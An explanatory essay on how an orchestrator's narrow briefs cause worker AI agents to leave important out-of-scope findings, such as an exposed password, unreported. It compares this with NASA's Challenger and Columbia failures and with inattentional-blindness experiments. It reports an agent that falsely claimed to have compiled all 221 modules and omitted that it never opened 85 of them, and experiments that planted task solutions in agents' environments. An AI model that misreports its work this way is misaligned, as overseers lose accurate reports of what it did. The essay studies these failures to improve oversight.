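# How an orchestrator's instructions shape what worker AI agents leave unreported

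## What an orchestrator sends and what a worker sends back

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a file reader, takes in the result and chooses its next step, until it has finished the task or used up its budget. In many systems, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, gives one part to each worker agent and combines the results. (Software companies usually call workers subagents, and some researchers call them executors.) The brief is the text in which the orchestrator tells a worker what to do and what to return, and the report is the final message the worker sends back. In coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the orchestrator can write the briefs itself, and people can also write standing instructions for workers in advance.

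A worker reads far more than it reports. An out-of-scope observation is something a worker comes across that its brief did not ask about. Most are trivial, but a few matter more than the answer to the assigned question, and these can go unreported even when every agent has done its assigned work correctly. How this happens depends first on how the orchestrator and worker exchange text.

### Why workers have a context of their own

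A language model processes only the text in its context window, which holds its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. Engineers measure this text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. In *Subagents*, a chapter of a guide for programmers, Willison writes that the limit is usually about 1,000,000 tokens and that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000.

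A model's performance declines well before its context window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information from its context less accurately as tokens accumulate. This happens partly because the transformer, the architecture behind these models, relates every token to every other. A text of n tokens has n² pairs, so ten times as much text has a hundred times as many. OpenAI's *Subagents* adds a second problem, "context pollution", where logs, error messages and search notes bury the requirements and decisions that the main agent needs.

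Both companies recommend isolation, in which the worker reads noisy material in its own context window and sends the orchestrator a summary. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a customer-support agent has to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history would add more than 2,000 tokens to its context, nearly all of them irrelevant to the fault. A separate worker reads the history and passes on 50 to 100 tokens. On larger jobs, according to Anthropic, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens and return 1,000 to 2,000. A worker that reads 40,000 tokens and returns 1,500 has passed on less than 4% of what it read.

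That reduction is the purpose of the design, since filling the orchestrator's context has its own drawbacks. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* advises using a worker when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or files that the user will not need again. Someone therefore has to predict, before the worker has read anything, that the raw material will not matter later, and that prediction is wrong when the worker comes across something important outside its scope.

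### What crosses the boundary

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for programmers who build on Claude, lists what a worker starts with: its own standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, usually a file of notes about the project, and the brief. The worker does not get the orchestrator's conversation, tool results or instructions. If it needs a file path, an error message or an earlier decision, the orchestrator has to write it into the brief.

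Willison asked Claude Code to change how a blog displays revisions of its chapters, and Claude Code first sent a search worker to find the existing code. The brief, which Willison prints, listed four kinds of thing to look for (page templates, Python code, JavaScript and style rules) and named the directories and keywords to try. The worker reported the file, the line numbers and how the code worked, which was enough for the orchestrator to begin editing. The brief was good for its purpose, but Claude Code did not ask the worker to report anything else it might notice about the site.

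An orchestrator can also leave out details that a worker needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents, describes an orchestrator that delegated the coding of a compliance-review tool without naming the data field that held the uploaded file. The worker's code looked for the file under three other names, so the finished tool never read the contract it was supposed to review. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three policies for what to send workers, using 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of problems for general-purpose assistants. Workers scored best when the orchestrator selected the relevant parts of the history for them. Those given only the task instruction lacked cues from earlier steps, and those given the whole history had to contend with irrelevant material.

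The return path is narrower. Anthropic states that the worker's intermediate tool calls and their results stay inside the worker and that only the final message goes back. *RobotUse* (2026), which applies the arrangement to robots, writes it as a formula:

Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ ⊕ (gᵢ, ρ(hᵢ))

Here Hᵢ is the orchestrator's history before it delegates, gᵢ is the subgoal it hands over, hᵢ is everything that happens in the worker's own context, and ρ(hᵢ) is the report drawn from it. The symbol ⊕ means "append". The orchestrator's history grows only by the handoff and the report, so the orchestrator never sees anything in hᵢ that ρ leaves out. The worker itself applies ρ. *Context Cartography* (2026) notes that workers in the subagent design it examines filter implicitly, as part of their own reasoning, and that users have no setting to control how finely the workers filter.

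What a worker leaves out of its report is usually still stored. Claude Code saves each worker's transcript in a separate file, and an orchestrator can resume many kinds of worker with their full history and ask them further questions. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, lets a user open a worker's thread and read it. But a person or an orchestrator needs a reason to look, and that reason would normally come from the report. Claude Code also offers a partial exception to worker isolation called a fork, which starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation. A fork therefore has more context about the wider job than an ordinary worker, but it still returns only its final message.

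Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured what may be one effect of this boundary. They gave four models factual questions to look up on the web, either as a single agent or through an orchestrator and workers running the same model. When websites refused access, a single agent could see the refusal and try elsewhere, and it still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate every lookup. In one case a worker could not open a World Bank page and did not mention it, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. The boundary probably accounts for only part of the difference, because delegation also caused other errors, including briefs that described a book as a film.

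### A stale schedule and an exposed password

A blocked web page concerns the worker's assigned question, but a worker can also notice things that don't. This could happen under a brief in UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides on working with coding agents. The orchestrator wants to know why a published PDF schedule is out of date. The brief has the four fields that the slides recommend: objective, output, tools and boundaries. The worker must find the cause and return it with the file and line that prove it and one minimal fix. It may search and read files in two folders, web and slides, and do a dry run of the build program. It may not edit anything or redesign the build system, and it must stop after one testable cause or twelve minutes.

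Suppose the worker discovers that the build instructions omit a shared file the PDF depends on, so changing that file does not trigger a new PDF. Suppose also, though this is not in the slides, that along the way it opened a configuration file in the web folder containing the password to a live database in plain text, where anyone with access to the project can read it. The worker correctly reports the cause, the line and the fix, but does not mention the exposed password. The orchestrator repairs the schedule, and the job ends with the password still in the file.

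This worker has not softened bad news about its own task. An agent did that in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) when it reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program and did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Nor has this worker written down a finding that was then lost because of a fixed format. That can happen under a brief in *PROBE* (2026) that requires a verdict in a set data format and warns that verdicts in ordinary prose "are silently discarded".

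### Four points at which the password can drop out

The worker may not notice the password, may notice it without seeing that it matters, or may see that it matters and leave it out. Or it may report the password to an orchestrator that doesn't pass it on. In the first three cases the orchestrator receives the same report, so no one can tell from the report alone which remedy would have helped.

For a model, registering a piece of text can only mean that the text affects its later reasoning or actions. A search through two folders may print hundreds of lines, and the password is one of them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested how agents respond to such finds by planting complete solutions to the assigned tasks in their working environment. In 97.54% of runs on a benchmark of everyday digital chores, gpt-oss-120b displayed documentation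 for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". It used the command in 0.53%. A model might notice such a command and treat it as off limits, so failure to use it is weaker evidence of an oversight than it seems. The models tested also date from 2025, but newer agents miss things too. *FeatureArc* (2026), whose agents include Claude Opus 5.5, had them extend software in stages and found that after a failed stage they left their earlier errors unnoticed 94.9% of the time. A programming error is harder to spot than a password in plain text, so that figure probably overstates the risk in the schedule example.

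Anything that changes how the worker reads could help at this point. When Engländer and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high on a set of command-line tasks, the share of discovered solutions that it examined or used rose from about 18% to 46%. Instructions to investigate every discovered file also helped. Another agent or a person could also read the same material with an open question.

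A worker that notices the password may still assume it is harmless, because programmers often put dummy passwords in configuration files for testing. The orchestrator may be the only one that knows whether this password opens a live database and whether the project is about to become public, and it had no reason to mention either fact in a brief about a PDF. The orchestrator can supply that context by adding a sentence to the brief about what the whole job is for and what would count as serious, or by using a fork instead of a fresh worker. More reasoning effort will not give the worker a missing fact unless the worker looks for it.

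The brief can easily lead a worker to leave out a finding it recognizes as important, though this sounds like the least likely of the four. The orchestrator asked for a cause, a line and a fix, and a password is none of these. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave models written descriptions of chest scans that contained both a lung nodule and a life-threatening condition, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous condition almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. The models could evidently recognize the danger, but the experiment cannot establish whether they did so while working on the nodule, so the omissions may belong to this point or to the one before it. Claude Opus 4.8 usually reported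 the danger despite the narrow instruction, and in one answer introduced it as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request".

If the brief's wording keeps a worker from reporting a finding, the orchestrator can add an instruction to report anything unexpected, whether or not it bears on the question. It can also give the worker a tool or address, separate from the report, for raising problems, so that doing so does not interfere with the answer.

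None of this is enough if the orchestrator discards what it receives. Orchestrators seem to reject workers' answers outright only rarely. Stojanovska and colleagues found that they disputed correct answers in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. But the orchestrators had asked for those answers, and they have less reason to attend to a remark they didn't request. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) planted constraints and identifying strings in the messages of agent teams and checked whether they reached the end. An agent that combined several inputs tended to drop a constraint that appeared in only one of them, and its output still looked complete. The four models tested were small, and stronger orchestrators may do better. But an orchestrator could drop a password in the same way if it appears in only one of five reports and has nothing to do with the schedule.

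Asking workers to report more does not determine how the orchestrator uses the extra information. When Stojanovska and colleagues told workers to name the web pages they could not open, accuracy on questions about economic growth rose from 0.35 to 0.44 for GPT-5 and fell from 0.73 to 0.64 for gpt-oss-120b, with every lookup delegated in both cases. Remedies at this last point therefore have to change how the orchestrator behaves or bypass it. Anthropic warns that the orchestrator may summarize a worker's report in its own answer, and suggests instructing it to reproduce the report word for word. UT Austin recommends that a worker save its findings in a file and that later agents read the original, because retelling loses source links, qualifiers and open questions first. If workers could report directly to a person, the orchestrator would not receive the password.

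## How narrow assignments hide warnings from people

Large organizations, like orchestrators, divide their work largely because no one can read everything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied what this can conceal by examining the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments, helped lift the shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments to keep hot gas from escaping. Each joint had two, so that the second could hold if the first failed. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, and that morning a joint failed completely. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* puts the temperature that morning at 36°F.

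A presidential commission found that Thiokol engineers had argued against launching in the cold and that managers at NASA, the US space agency, had overridden them. Vaughan expected to write about managers who knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that this plan failed in the thirteenth month, when she checked three of the most controversial "violations" and found that NASA's rules allowed all of them. After reading more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews, she concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. Nobody had needed to hide anything, so her account is a better guide to worker agents than a story of concealment would be. The worker that fixes the schedule and leaves out the password is also doing what its instructions require.

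### Mixed, weak and routine signals

NASA's engineers expected every shuttle to come back damaged, because the design had no precedent and no test could reproduce all the forces of a real flight. After each mission, a work group of engineers and managers examined the boosters, explained any damage and recommended whether to fly again. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), an article for wildland firefighters, Vaughan describes how the group repeatedly treated some damage as a sign of danger, analyzed it and then reclassified it as acceptable. She calls this the normalization of deviance. One cause was the pattern in which the evidence arrived, and she distinguishes three kinds of signal.

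A mixed signal is a sign of danger followed by signs that all is well. When the engineers found damage at a joint, they looked for the cause, which could be as small as a piece of lint on an O-ring, and corrected it. Several flights then came back with no damage, which seemed to confirm that the problem was over.

A weak signal is hard to interpret, or seems after analysis to come from circumstances that are unlikely to recur. In January 1985 a shuttle stood on its launch pad through three nights of about 20°F and came back with the worst O-ring damage yet. The engineers suspected the cold but had no proof. Other things had damaged O-rings before, and they did not expect Florida to have such a run of cold nights again. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly recalled that there was "no scramble to get temperature data".

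The data already existed, but the work group had never compared temperature and damage across all the launches. According to Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, later did so and found a conclusive correlation. "Weak" therefore describes how the anomaly looked to the group at the time, not how strong the available evidence was.

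A routine signal is one that occurs so often it looks normal. From mid-1985, hot gas eroded O-rings on every flight. The engineers had introduced a procedure to make sure the rings sat in the right position, but it also made erosion more likely. They accepted this because they trusted the second ring to hold. When the erosion appeared as they had predicted, they took it as evidence that they understood the joint.

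These definitions all concern how an anomaly looks to the people responsible for judging it, as the work group was for the O-rings. They do not cover a worker that recognizes an exposed password as dangerous but leaves it out of its report because the brief was about a schedule. A worker that dismisses the password as a probable dummy is closer to Vaughan's case of a weak signal, because it has interpreted something ambiguous as harmless. Vaughan has a separate concept for the effect of the assignment itself.

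### How structural secrecy passes a judgment upward

The work group accepted O-ring damage for years, and Vaughan argues that no one outside it stepped in because of structural secrecy. This is the way an organization's structure, including its relations with its regulators, keeps people from knowing and understanding what others in it are doing. Separate units, levels of management and physical distance keep people from seeing one another's work. Specialists use terms that outsiders cannot follow. Rules that require wide distribution of information can produce more paper than anyone reads, and executive summaries leave things out to convey the main points.

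NASA had tried to guard against this with a four-level process called Flight Readiness Review. Before every launch, each work group presented its assessment to people from outside the group who looked aggressively for flaws. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers received far more information than they could absorb. They relied on the work groups' briefings and, in Vaughan's words, "could only challenge what was presented to them". Vaughan also notes, in *System Effects*, that NASA's safety staff could not run their own tests and that a problem reached them only if the engineers had already classed it as serious.

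In a chapter of *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan describes how the work group interpreted an anomaly as weak, mixed or routine, and "that diagnosis was what got passed up the hierarchy". The reviewers saw the diagnosis with the group's supporting analysis, found no flaw in it and approved the flight. Their approval then became part of the official basis for assessing the next flight, so the group's judgment appeared confirmed although no one above had added any evidence. Vaughan stresses that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings, but the agency's structure hid how serious the problem was.

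A password could go unreported in the same way. The worker might find a database password in the configuration files, take it for a dummy, and report that it found nothing unusual. The orchestrator then has only that report to go on, because no other agent read the files. If the worker had instead reported the password as "probably a test value", an orchestrator that knew it was real could have corrected the mistake. A report that gives only the worker's verdict prevents that correction, even when the worker was trying to be thorough.

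A narrow sense of their jobs also kept people quiet the night before the Challenger launch. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. Thiokol then left the line for a private discussion, in which four of its managers reversed the recommendation. When NASA managers asked whether anyone had more to say, no one spoke. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that a senior NASA manager had been listing the people to call to stop the launch.

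Others on the line had information that might have changed the outcome. Vaughan writes that some deferred to authority and some thought they had not worked on the boosters recently enough to speak. The second group is the closest match in her account to a worker agent that omits what its brief did not ask for.

### Where the comparison with worker agents breaks down

Vaughan often builds theories by comparing very different settings, and in *Theorizing disaster* she advises explaining each case in its own terms first, so that it is not forced to fit the comparison. By that test, the structural half of her account applies well to orchestrators. Like NASA's reviewers, who depended on the work groups' briefings, an orchestrator depends on its workers' reports and cannot read everything. It is worse placed in one respect, because it usually has no instruction to question its workers, whereas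 NASA's reviewers had to question the engineers before every launch.

The idea that people grow used to an anomaly applies less well to worker agents. NASA's engineers accepted O-ring damage gradually, each decision setting a precedent for the next, and the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger. A worker that starts each job with an empty context doesn't remember earlier jobs, so the same exposed password would be new to it each time, even if it appeared in a hundred of them.

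A worker can inherit this habit from stored text. For example, the project notes that workers start with may say that the passwords in the web folder are test values and need no comment. If a programmer later connects a live database, every new worker will still start with instructions to treat those passwords as routine. The NASA engineers remembered the analysis behind their judgment, and by 1985 some of them had begun to doubt it, but the worker has only the conclusion. However, a line in a file is much easier to find and remove than the assumptions Vaughan found at NASA, which people followed without knowing that they held them. Anyone who writes standing instructions for workers can look for lines about what to ignore and check whether the reasons still apply.

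Unlike its workers, an orchestrator keeps its history throughout a job, so it could in principle come to discount a warning that one worker after another repeats.

A larger difference is that the engineers did report many of their warnings. They wrote memos about O-ring erosion, and the night before the launch they told NASA not to go ahead. An instruction to report anything unexpected would probably not have saved Challenger. The failure was mostly in how people interpreted the reports, which is closer to a worker misjudging the password or an orchestrator receiving the warning and not acting on it.

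The final warning failed partly because NASA applied the same standard of proof to a warning as to a recommendation to fly. Its engineering culture required numbers. Thiokol's charts set a limit of 53°F but also included data suggesting that the O-rings would hold at 30°F, and data showing problems at 75°F. Vaughan argues that NASA was right to demand quantitative evidence before launching, but that the engineers' concerns and hunches should have been enough to stop a launch. The brief about the PDF schedule could cause the same confusion, because it requires the worker to return the file and line that prove the cause. That requirement is sensible for the answer, but a worker that applies it to everything it mentions will leave out any suspicion it cannot prove.

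The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 is in some ways a closer match. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. Foam had struck shuttles for years, but the chapter in *NASA Cultures* notes that engineers had not written a series of worried memos about it, as they had about the O-rings.

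NASA had expected damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the design stage and had budgeted for replacing them, so when foam damaged tiles on the first flight, in 1981, it classed the damage as a maintenance problem. NASA had this category before anyone had seen the foam damage, just as an orchestrator writes a brief before the worker has read anything. When foam later struck Columbia, alarmed engineers tried to get satellite images of the shuttle, but managers blocked the attempts because the engineers had not followed the proper procedure.

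### Experiments on what people overlook

At NASA, narrow assignments came together with deadlines, rank and angry managers, so Vaughan's case cannot show how much effect an assignment has by itself. Psychologists have come closer to measuring that effect by showing people the same scene with different instructions. They use the term "inattentional blindness" for failing to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else.

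*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) describes an early version of the experiment by the psychologist Ulric Neisser and colleagues. Neisser's team superimposed films of two ball games and asked viewers to press a key whenever one team made a pass. After about 30 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella walked across the screen, staying in view for about four seconds. Only 6 of 28 viewers reported her, even when the experimenters asked them directly. Among viewers who first practiced the task twice, 48% noticed her. People who watched the film without a task always noticed her.

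Simons and Chabris revived the method, using a person in a gorilla suit as well as a woman with an umbrella. About half of the viewers who were counting passes failed to notice the gorilla. Viewers were less likely to notice the intruder when the counting was harder, and more likely when it resembled the players they were watching. Its distance from those players made no apparent difference. People can therefore look in the right place and still miss something they are not looking for.

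Training does not remove the effect. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla about the size of a matchbook. According to Shin, 83% of the radiologists did not report it, and many of them had looked straight at it. A gorilla has no medical significance, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five such studies of radiologists, some of which used findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. Shin cites evidence that radiologists miss these findings too and that experience does not protect them.

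A case from an eye hospital, which Shin also cites, shows how serious such an omission can be. A specialist referred a 49-year-old man with a dark spot on the white of his left eye and asked the hospital to rule out melanoma, a type of cancer. Ten years earlier, a piece of metal had pierced the same eye. Twelve ophthalmologists examined him for a few minutes each. They correctly identified the spot as a metal fragment, not a tumor, and concluded that he did not need surgery. Then one of them pointed out something the other eleven had missed, that the iris of the injured eye was darker than the other. This is a classic sign that iron is poisoning the eye, which is likely to end in blindness unless a surgeon removes the metal.

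This was a single case, with no comparison group of doctors who saw the patient without being asked about melanoma, so it can't show how much the question contributed. But it is closer to the schedule example than the gorilla studies are, because the doctors answered the question correctly and the reassuring answer nearly led them to leave the metal where it was.

Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index, daily step count and sex of a number of people. They asked all the students what they could conclude from it, and also gave about half of them three specific hypotheses to test. When plotted, the data points formed a picture of a gorilla. The students without hypotheses were more likely to find it (odds ratio 4.8).

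Yanai and Lercher describe this as almost five times more likely, but the figure compares odds, not probabilities. If a quarter of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62% of the others did, or roughly two and a half times as many. The study had only 33 students, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Its p-value of 0.034 means that if the hypotheses had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about 3% of such studies. The most useful detail for anyone who writes briefs may be that the students with hypotheses had also received the open question, and it did not make up for the specific ones beside it.

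Felin and colleagues (2021) object that no one can observe without a hypothesis, and that hypotheses are the main source of discoveries. They have a point about the comparison group, since "what do you conclude from the dataset?" is also a question, and students need some idea of what might be there before they think to plot the data. The objection does not explain away the difference between the groups, but it suggests that an orchestrator cannot get a neutral account of everything in a folder just by leaving out the specific question, because an open brief also directs a worker's attention, though less narrowly.

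### Not seeing and not reporting

A person who does not mention a gorilla may not have noticed it, may have noticed it and forgotten, or may have thought it not worth mentioning. The umbrella experiments are evidence against the third explanation, because most viewers still did not report the woman when the experimenters asked about her.

Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation. As Simons and Chabris recount, Becklen and Cervone (1983) stopped the film right after the woman left the screen, and 33% of viewers had noticed her, compared with 35% of those who watched to the end. When they stopped it with her halfway across, only 7% mentioned her, although viewers could accurately describe where the players were. Viewers who notice the intruder sometimes smile or laugh, while the others show no outward sign.

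The line between seeing and not seeing may be less sharp than these results suggest. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports newer work that found evidence of some awareness even in people who did not knowingly see the object. But awareness that a person can't put into words would not help a colleague who is waiting for a report.

People also leave out things they have plainly seen. The man with the metal in his eye had noticed the color change but thought it irrelevant. On the night before the Challenger launch, one engineer expected a catastrophe and said nothing, because under NASA's norms he lacked the standing to speak. Asking either of them to look harder would not have helped, because the patient needed to know that the color of his eye mattered and the engineer needed permission to speak.

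Telling people to expect something can help them notice it. Simons and Chabris describe experiments by Mack and Rock in which people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. When the cross appeared off to one side and an unexpected object appeared exactly where people were looking, about 75% missed the object. The experimenters then asked whether they had seen anything else, which hinted that something might appear. After that, people typically detected the object while still judging the cross.

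When a model omits a finding under a narrow brief, Shin attributes the omission to what the model reports rather than to a human-like limit on what it can take in, partly because transformers do not have the same attention bottleneck. If that is right, the human experiments show how strongly an instruction can narrow a report, but they do not explain why this happens in a model. A person who never noticed the gorilla cannot recall it later, but a worker usually still has the configuration file in its context, so asking the worker what else was in the file might still bring up the password.

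## How the wording of a brief limits what gets reported

The brief about the PDF schedule has four fields, and each could keep the exposed password out of the report in a different way.

A worker uses its objective to decide what is relevant. A worker asked to find out why a PDF is stale will search for the PDF's name, the build commands and file dates, and will read the results for clues about the build. If a configuration file lists the build's output folder on one line and the password on the next, the worker has a reason to use the folder but no reason to think about the password.

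The output field has room only for a cause, a file and line, and a fix, so the worker has nowhere to mention a password. This matters more when a program reads the report. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, some developers feed a model's output straight into an application that typically needs a precise format. An extra remark could cause an error, so the worker would have good reason to leave it out.

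The tools field determines which text reaches the worker. This worker can read only two folders, so it cannot see a password in a third. With a search tool that prints only matching lines, it would see even less, because a password in those two folders would appear only if its line matched the search. Asking the worker afterwards what else it saw would not recover text it never received.

The boundaries can end the search too early. The worker must stop after one testable cause or twelve minutes, so if it finds the missing dependency in the third minute, it may never open the configuration file. A worker could also take the ban on editing to mean that the rest of the website is not its concern, even though the ban doesn't limit what it can report.

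### Why orchestrators still need tight briefs

Loosening all four fields would cause other problems. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a web-research system in which workers know only what the brief tells them. They report that when a brief contains just a simple instruction, workers tend to search aimlessly or recheck facts the orchestrator has already confirmed. Anthropic's engineers found that vague briefs led workers in their own research system to duplicate work and leave gaps. If three workers all read the same folder because nobody assigned them different ones, a password in another folder also goes unreported.

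Lan and colleagues' remedy was a longer brief. Their orchestrator has to write as if to a new collaborator, explaining why the subtask matters, what it has established so far, what remains uncertain and which approaches it has already tried. The worker still has a narrow job, which is to gather evidence, test specific hypotheses and cite a source for every important conclusion. The orchestrator decides where the investigation goes next.

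A brief can therefore define the task strictly and still include plenty of context. In the password case, the most useful context to add is probably an explanation of why the subtask matters, because the worker can then judge what is relevant by that purpose and not only by the question.

The model that Lan and colleagues trained to delegate in this way scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions, compared with 43.4 for the model they started from. The gain combines the effects of the briefs, further training and a different way of managing context, so it doesn't show how much the briefs contributed. BrowseComp scores only the final answer, so it doesn't measure what workers noticed and left out.

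### Limits on action and limits on reporting

A coding agent needs firm limits on what it changes. If it fixes every problem it notices, a programmer who asked for one small fix has to review a dozen unrelated edits. Reporting a problem doesn't change the code, so an orchestrator can forbid unrelated fixes and still let the agent report what it finds.

In April 2025, OpenAI's prompt for Codex included the instruction to "ignore unrelated bugs or broken tests". An agent could reasonably take "ignore" to cover its report as well as its edits. In the later prompt for GPT-5.1, OpenAI tells the agent not to try to fix such bugs, but adds in parentheses that it may mention them to the user in its final message. OpenAI repeats this permission in the instructions about testing.

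The newer prompt revises an older one. OpenAI's change to the Codex source code, *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)*, added 96 lines to the older prompt and removed 36.

The maker of the code editor Zed publishes its agent's prompt on a page jokingly titled *Leaked Prompts*. Zed also tells its agent there not to fix unrelated bugs, "but you may mention them in your final message". The wording of this and several other passages is so close to OpenAI's that one company probably adapted the other's text or both used a common source. So the two prompts are weak evidence that the industry has settled on this rule.

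Both companies also used the word "may", so an agent that notices an unrelated bug follows the instruction whether or not it reports the bug.

These prompts are also written for an agent that talks to a person. OpenAI asks the agent to point out meaningful discoveries while it explores, and a user watching the screen would see them. If the same agent is a worker, an orchestrator that receives only its final message would miss them. Zed warns orchestrators that they will see only a worker's last message, and advises them to ask a worker that runs tests to include the relevant failing lines. That advice covers details of the assigned task, but not discoveries outside it, such as a password in a configuration file.

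### Length limits, severity thresholds and the word "only"

A length limit can make permission to mention a problem almost useless. In its GPT-5.1 prompt, OpenAI limits the final message to ten lines by default, and to two to five sentences or at most three bullet points when the change is up to about ten lines in a single file. The fix to the PDF schedule would be that small. The worker could need four sentences to report the cause, the line that proves it, the fix and the result of the dry run, which leaves one of the five for everything else it noticed.

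The agent may exceed the ten-line default when the user needs more detail, but it has to decide for itself whether a password justifies the extra length. An orchestrator can remove this conflict by exempting problems unrelated to the task from the limit.

Severity thresholds are hard to write well. "Mention other problems only if they are serious" is meant to keep workers from reporting every spelling mistake, but the worker then has to judge severity with less information than the orchestrator has. Suppose a worker finds a database password in some files and estimates a one in ten chance that it is real. The worker may leave it out as probably harmless. But if the orchestrator has been told that the files are about to become public, a one in ten chance of exposing a live database is worth reporting.

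A better threshold would depend on how bad the consequences would be if the harmless explanation were wrong. The worker would then report the password despite thinking it is probably a dummy, and could still leave out the spelling mistakes.

The word "only" in a brief has two plausible readings. Someone who writes "return only the cause, the line and the fix" probably wants to avoid an introduction and a long account of the search, but a worker that takes the phrase literally will also leave out the password. The orchestrator can avoid the ambiguity by naming what it does not want, for example "no introduction and no account of your search".

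"One" can have a similar effect. A worker that must return one testable cause has no reason to mention that it found two.

### Why a worker may read silence as a limit

The schedule brief does not forbid the worker from mentioning a password. The philosopher Paul Grice described how people handle such gaps in conversation. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Listeners expect this and draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out.

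If the orchestrator asks for the cause of a bug, the line it is on and a fix, a cooperative worker can infer that the orchestrator needs nothing else. If the report doesn't mention an exposed password, the orchestrator can infer that the worker didn't find one, because a cooperative worker would have mentioned it. Both inferences are reasonable, but together they can lead the orchestrator to miss a problem that the worker found and left out.

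Grice was writing about people, and a model trained on human writing may reproduce the same habit, but its later training offers a more direct explanation. Developers train models to follow instructions, and many also want short answers. The training examples may not reward extra observations. In selecting training runs for their model, Lan and colleagues kept an orchestrator's run only if its final answer was correct, and a worker's run only if it belonged to one of those orchestrator runs. Reporting a serious problem outside the question would not have made a worker's run more likely to be kept. Larger companies may select their examples differently.

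A worker also needs to know the purpose of the exchange to judge how much information it requires. Orchestrators sometimes fail to pass on much simpler things. In *AppSci-Bench*, where one agent plans a program and a worker writes the code from its instructions, the exact names of data fields went missing in about 10% of builds. One such missing name stopped the compliance tool from reading its contract.

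Weaker models had more trouble with this handoff, and it did not hurt the strongest. In one pair of conditions, Claude Opus 5 used about as many tokens in the benchmark's split system as in Claude Code and scored slightly higher, at 55.7% against 51.7%. That is encouraging, but a missing field name is easier to discover than a missing purpose, because the program fails without the right name. By contrast, a worker can repair the schedule perfectly without knowing that its files are about to become public.

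The orchestrator may not know the purpose either. In the benchmark, models and human participants had to interview a simulated business user who gave details only when asked. The best model, Opus 5, obtained 65% of the requirements, compared with 83% for human participants. If the orchestrator never asks what will happen to the website's files, it cannot put the answer in a brief.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

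A worker's behavior also depends on rules that its developer set before anyone wrote the brief. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Some rules are fixed, and others are defaults that a developer or user can change. Even implicit cues can override the weakest defaults, which OpenAI calls guidelines. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

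A narrow brief could lead a worker to set aside a guideline that favors offering useful extra information, because the worker might conclude from the brief's tone and format that the orchestrator does not want extras. Other defaults give way only to an explicit instruction. Whoever writes the brief does not need to work out which kind of default applies, because one sentence saying whether to report unrelated problems means the worker does not have to guess.

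OpenAI's rules are clearer about a worker that cannot do what its brief asks. A model that cannot fulfill an instruction should say so explicitly and carry on with the rest. For example, a worker told to take a figure from the World Bank's website should report if it cannot open the page. The rule does not cover the password example, because that worker fulfilled every instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

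OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to these rules that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both subjects matter to worker agents, which may receive a mistaken brief or be unable to open a web page.

Anthropic treats its published constitution for Claude as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and any other instruction, including a brief, should be consistent with its letter and spirit. This might help explain why Claude Opus 4.8 usually reported the dangerous condition in Shin's experiment when the request covered only the lung nodule. But Shin did not test that explanation, and Opus 4.8 could have differed from the other models for many reasons.

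### When the brief contains a false premise

The schedule brief is narrow but accurate. Orchestrators also write briefs that contain mistakes, and a worker that sticks to such a brief may leave out the fact that would expose the mistake.

Stojanovska and colleagues studied this with four sets of questions, on book publication years, Nobel laureates' ages, countries' economic growth and product launch years. Most questions bundled several independent items, such as five book titles, so an orchestrator could give each item to a separate worker. Each set covered both facts from before the models' training data ended and newer facts that the models would have to look up.

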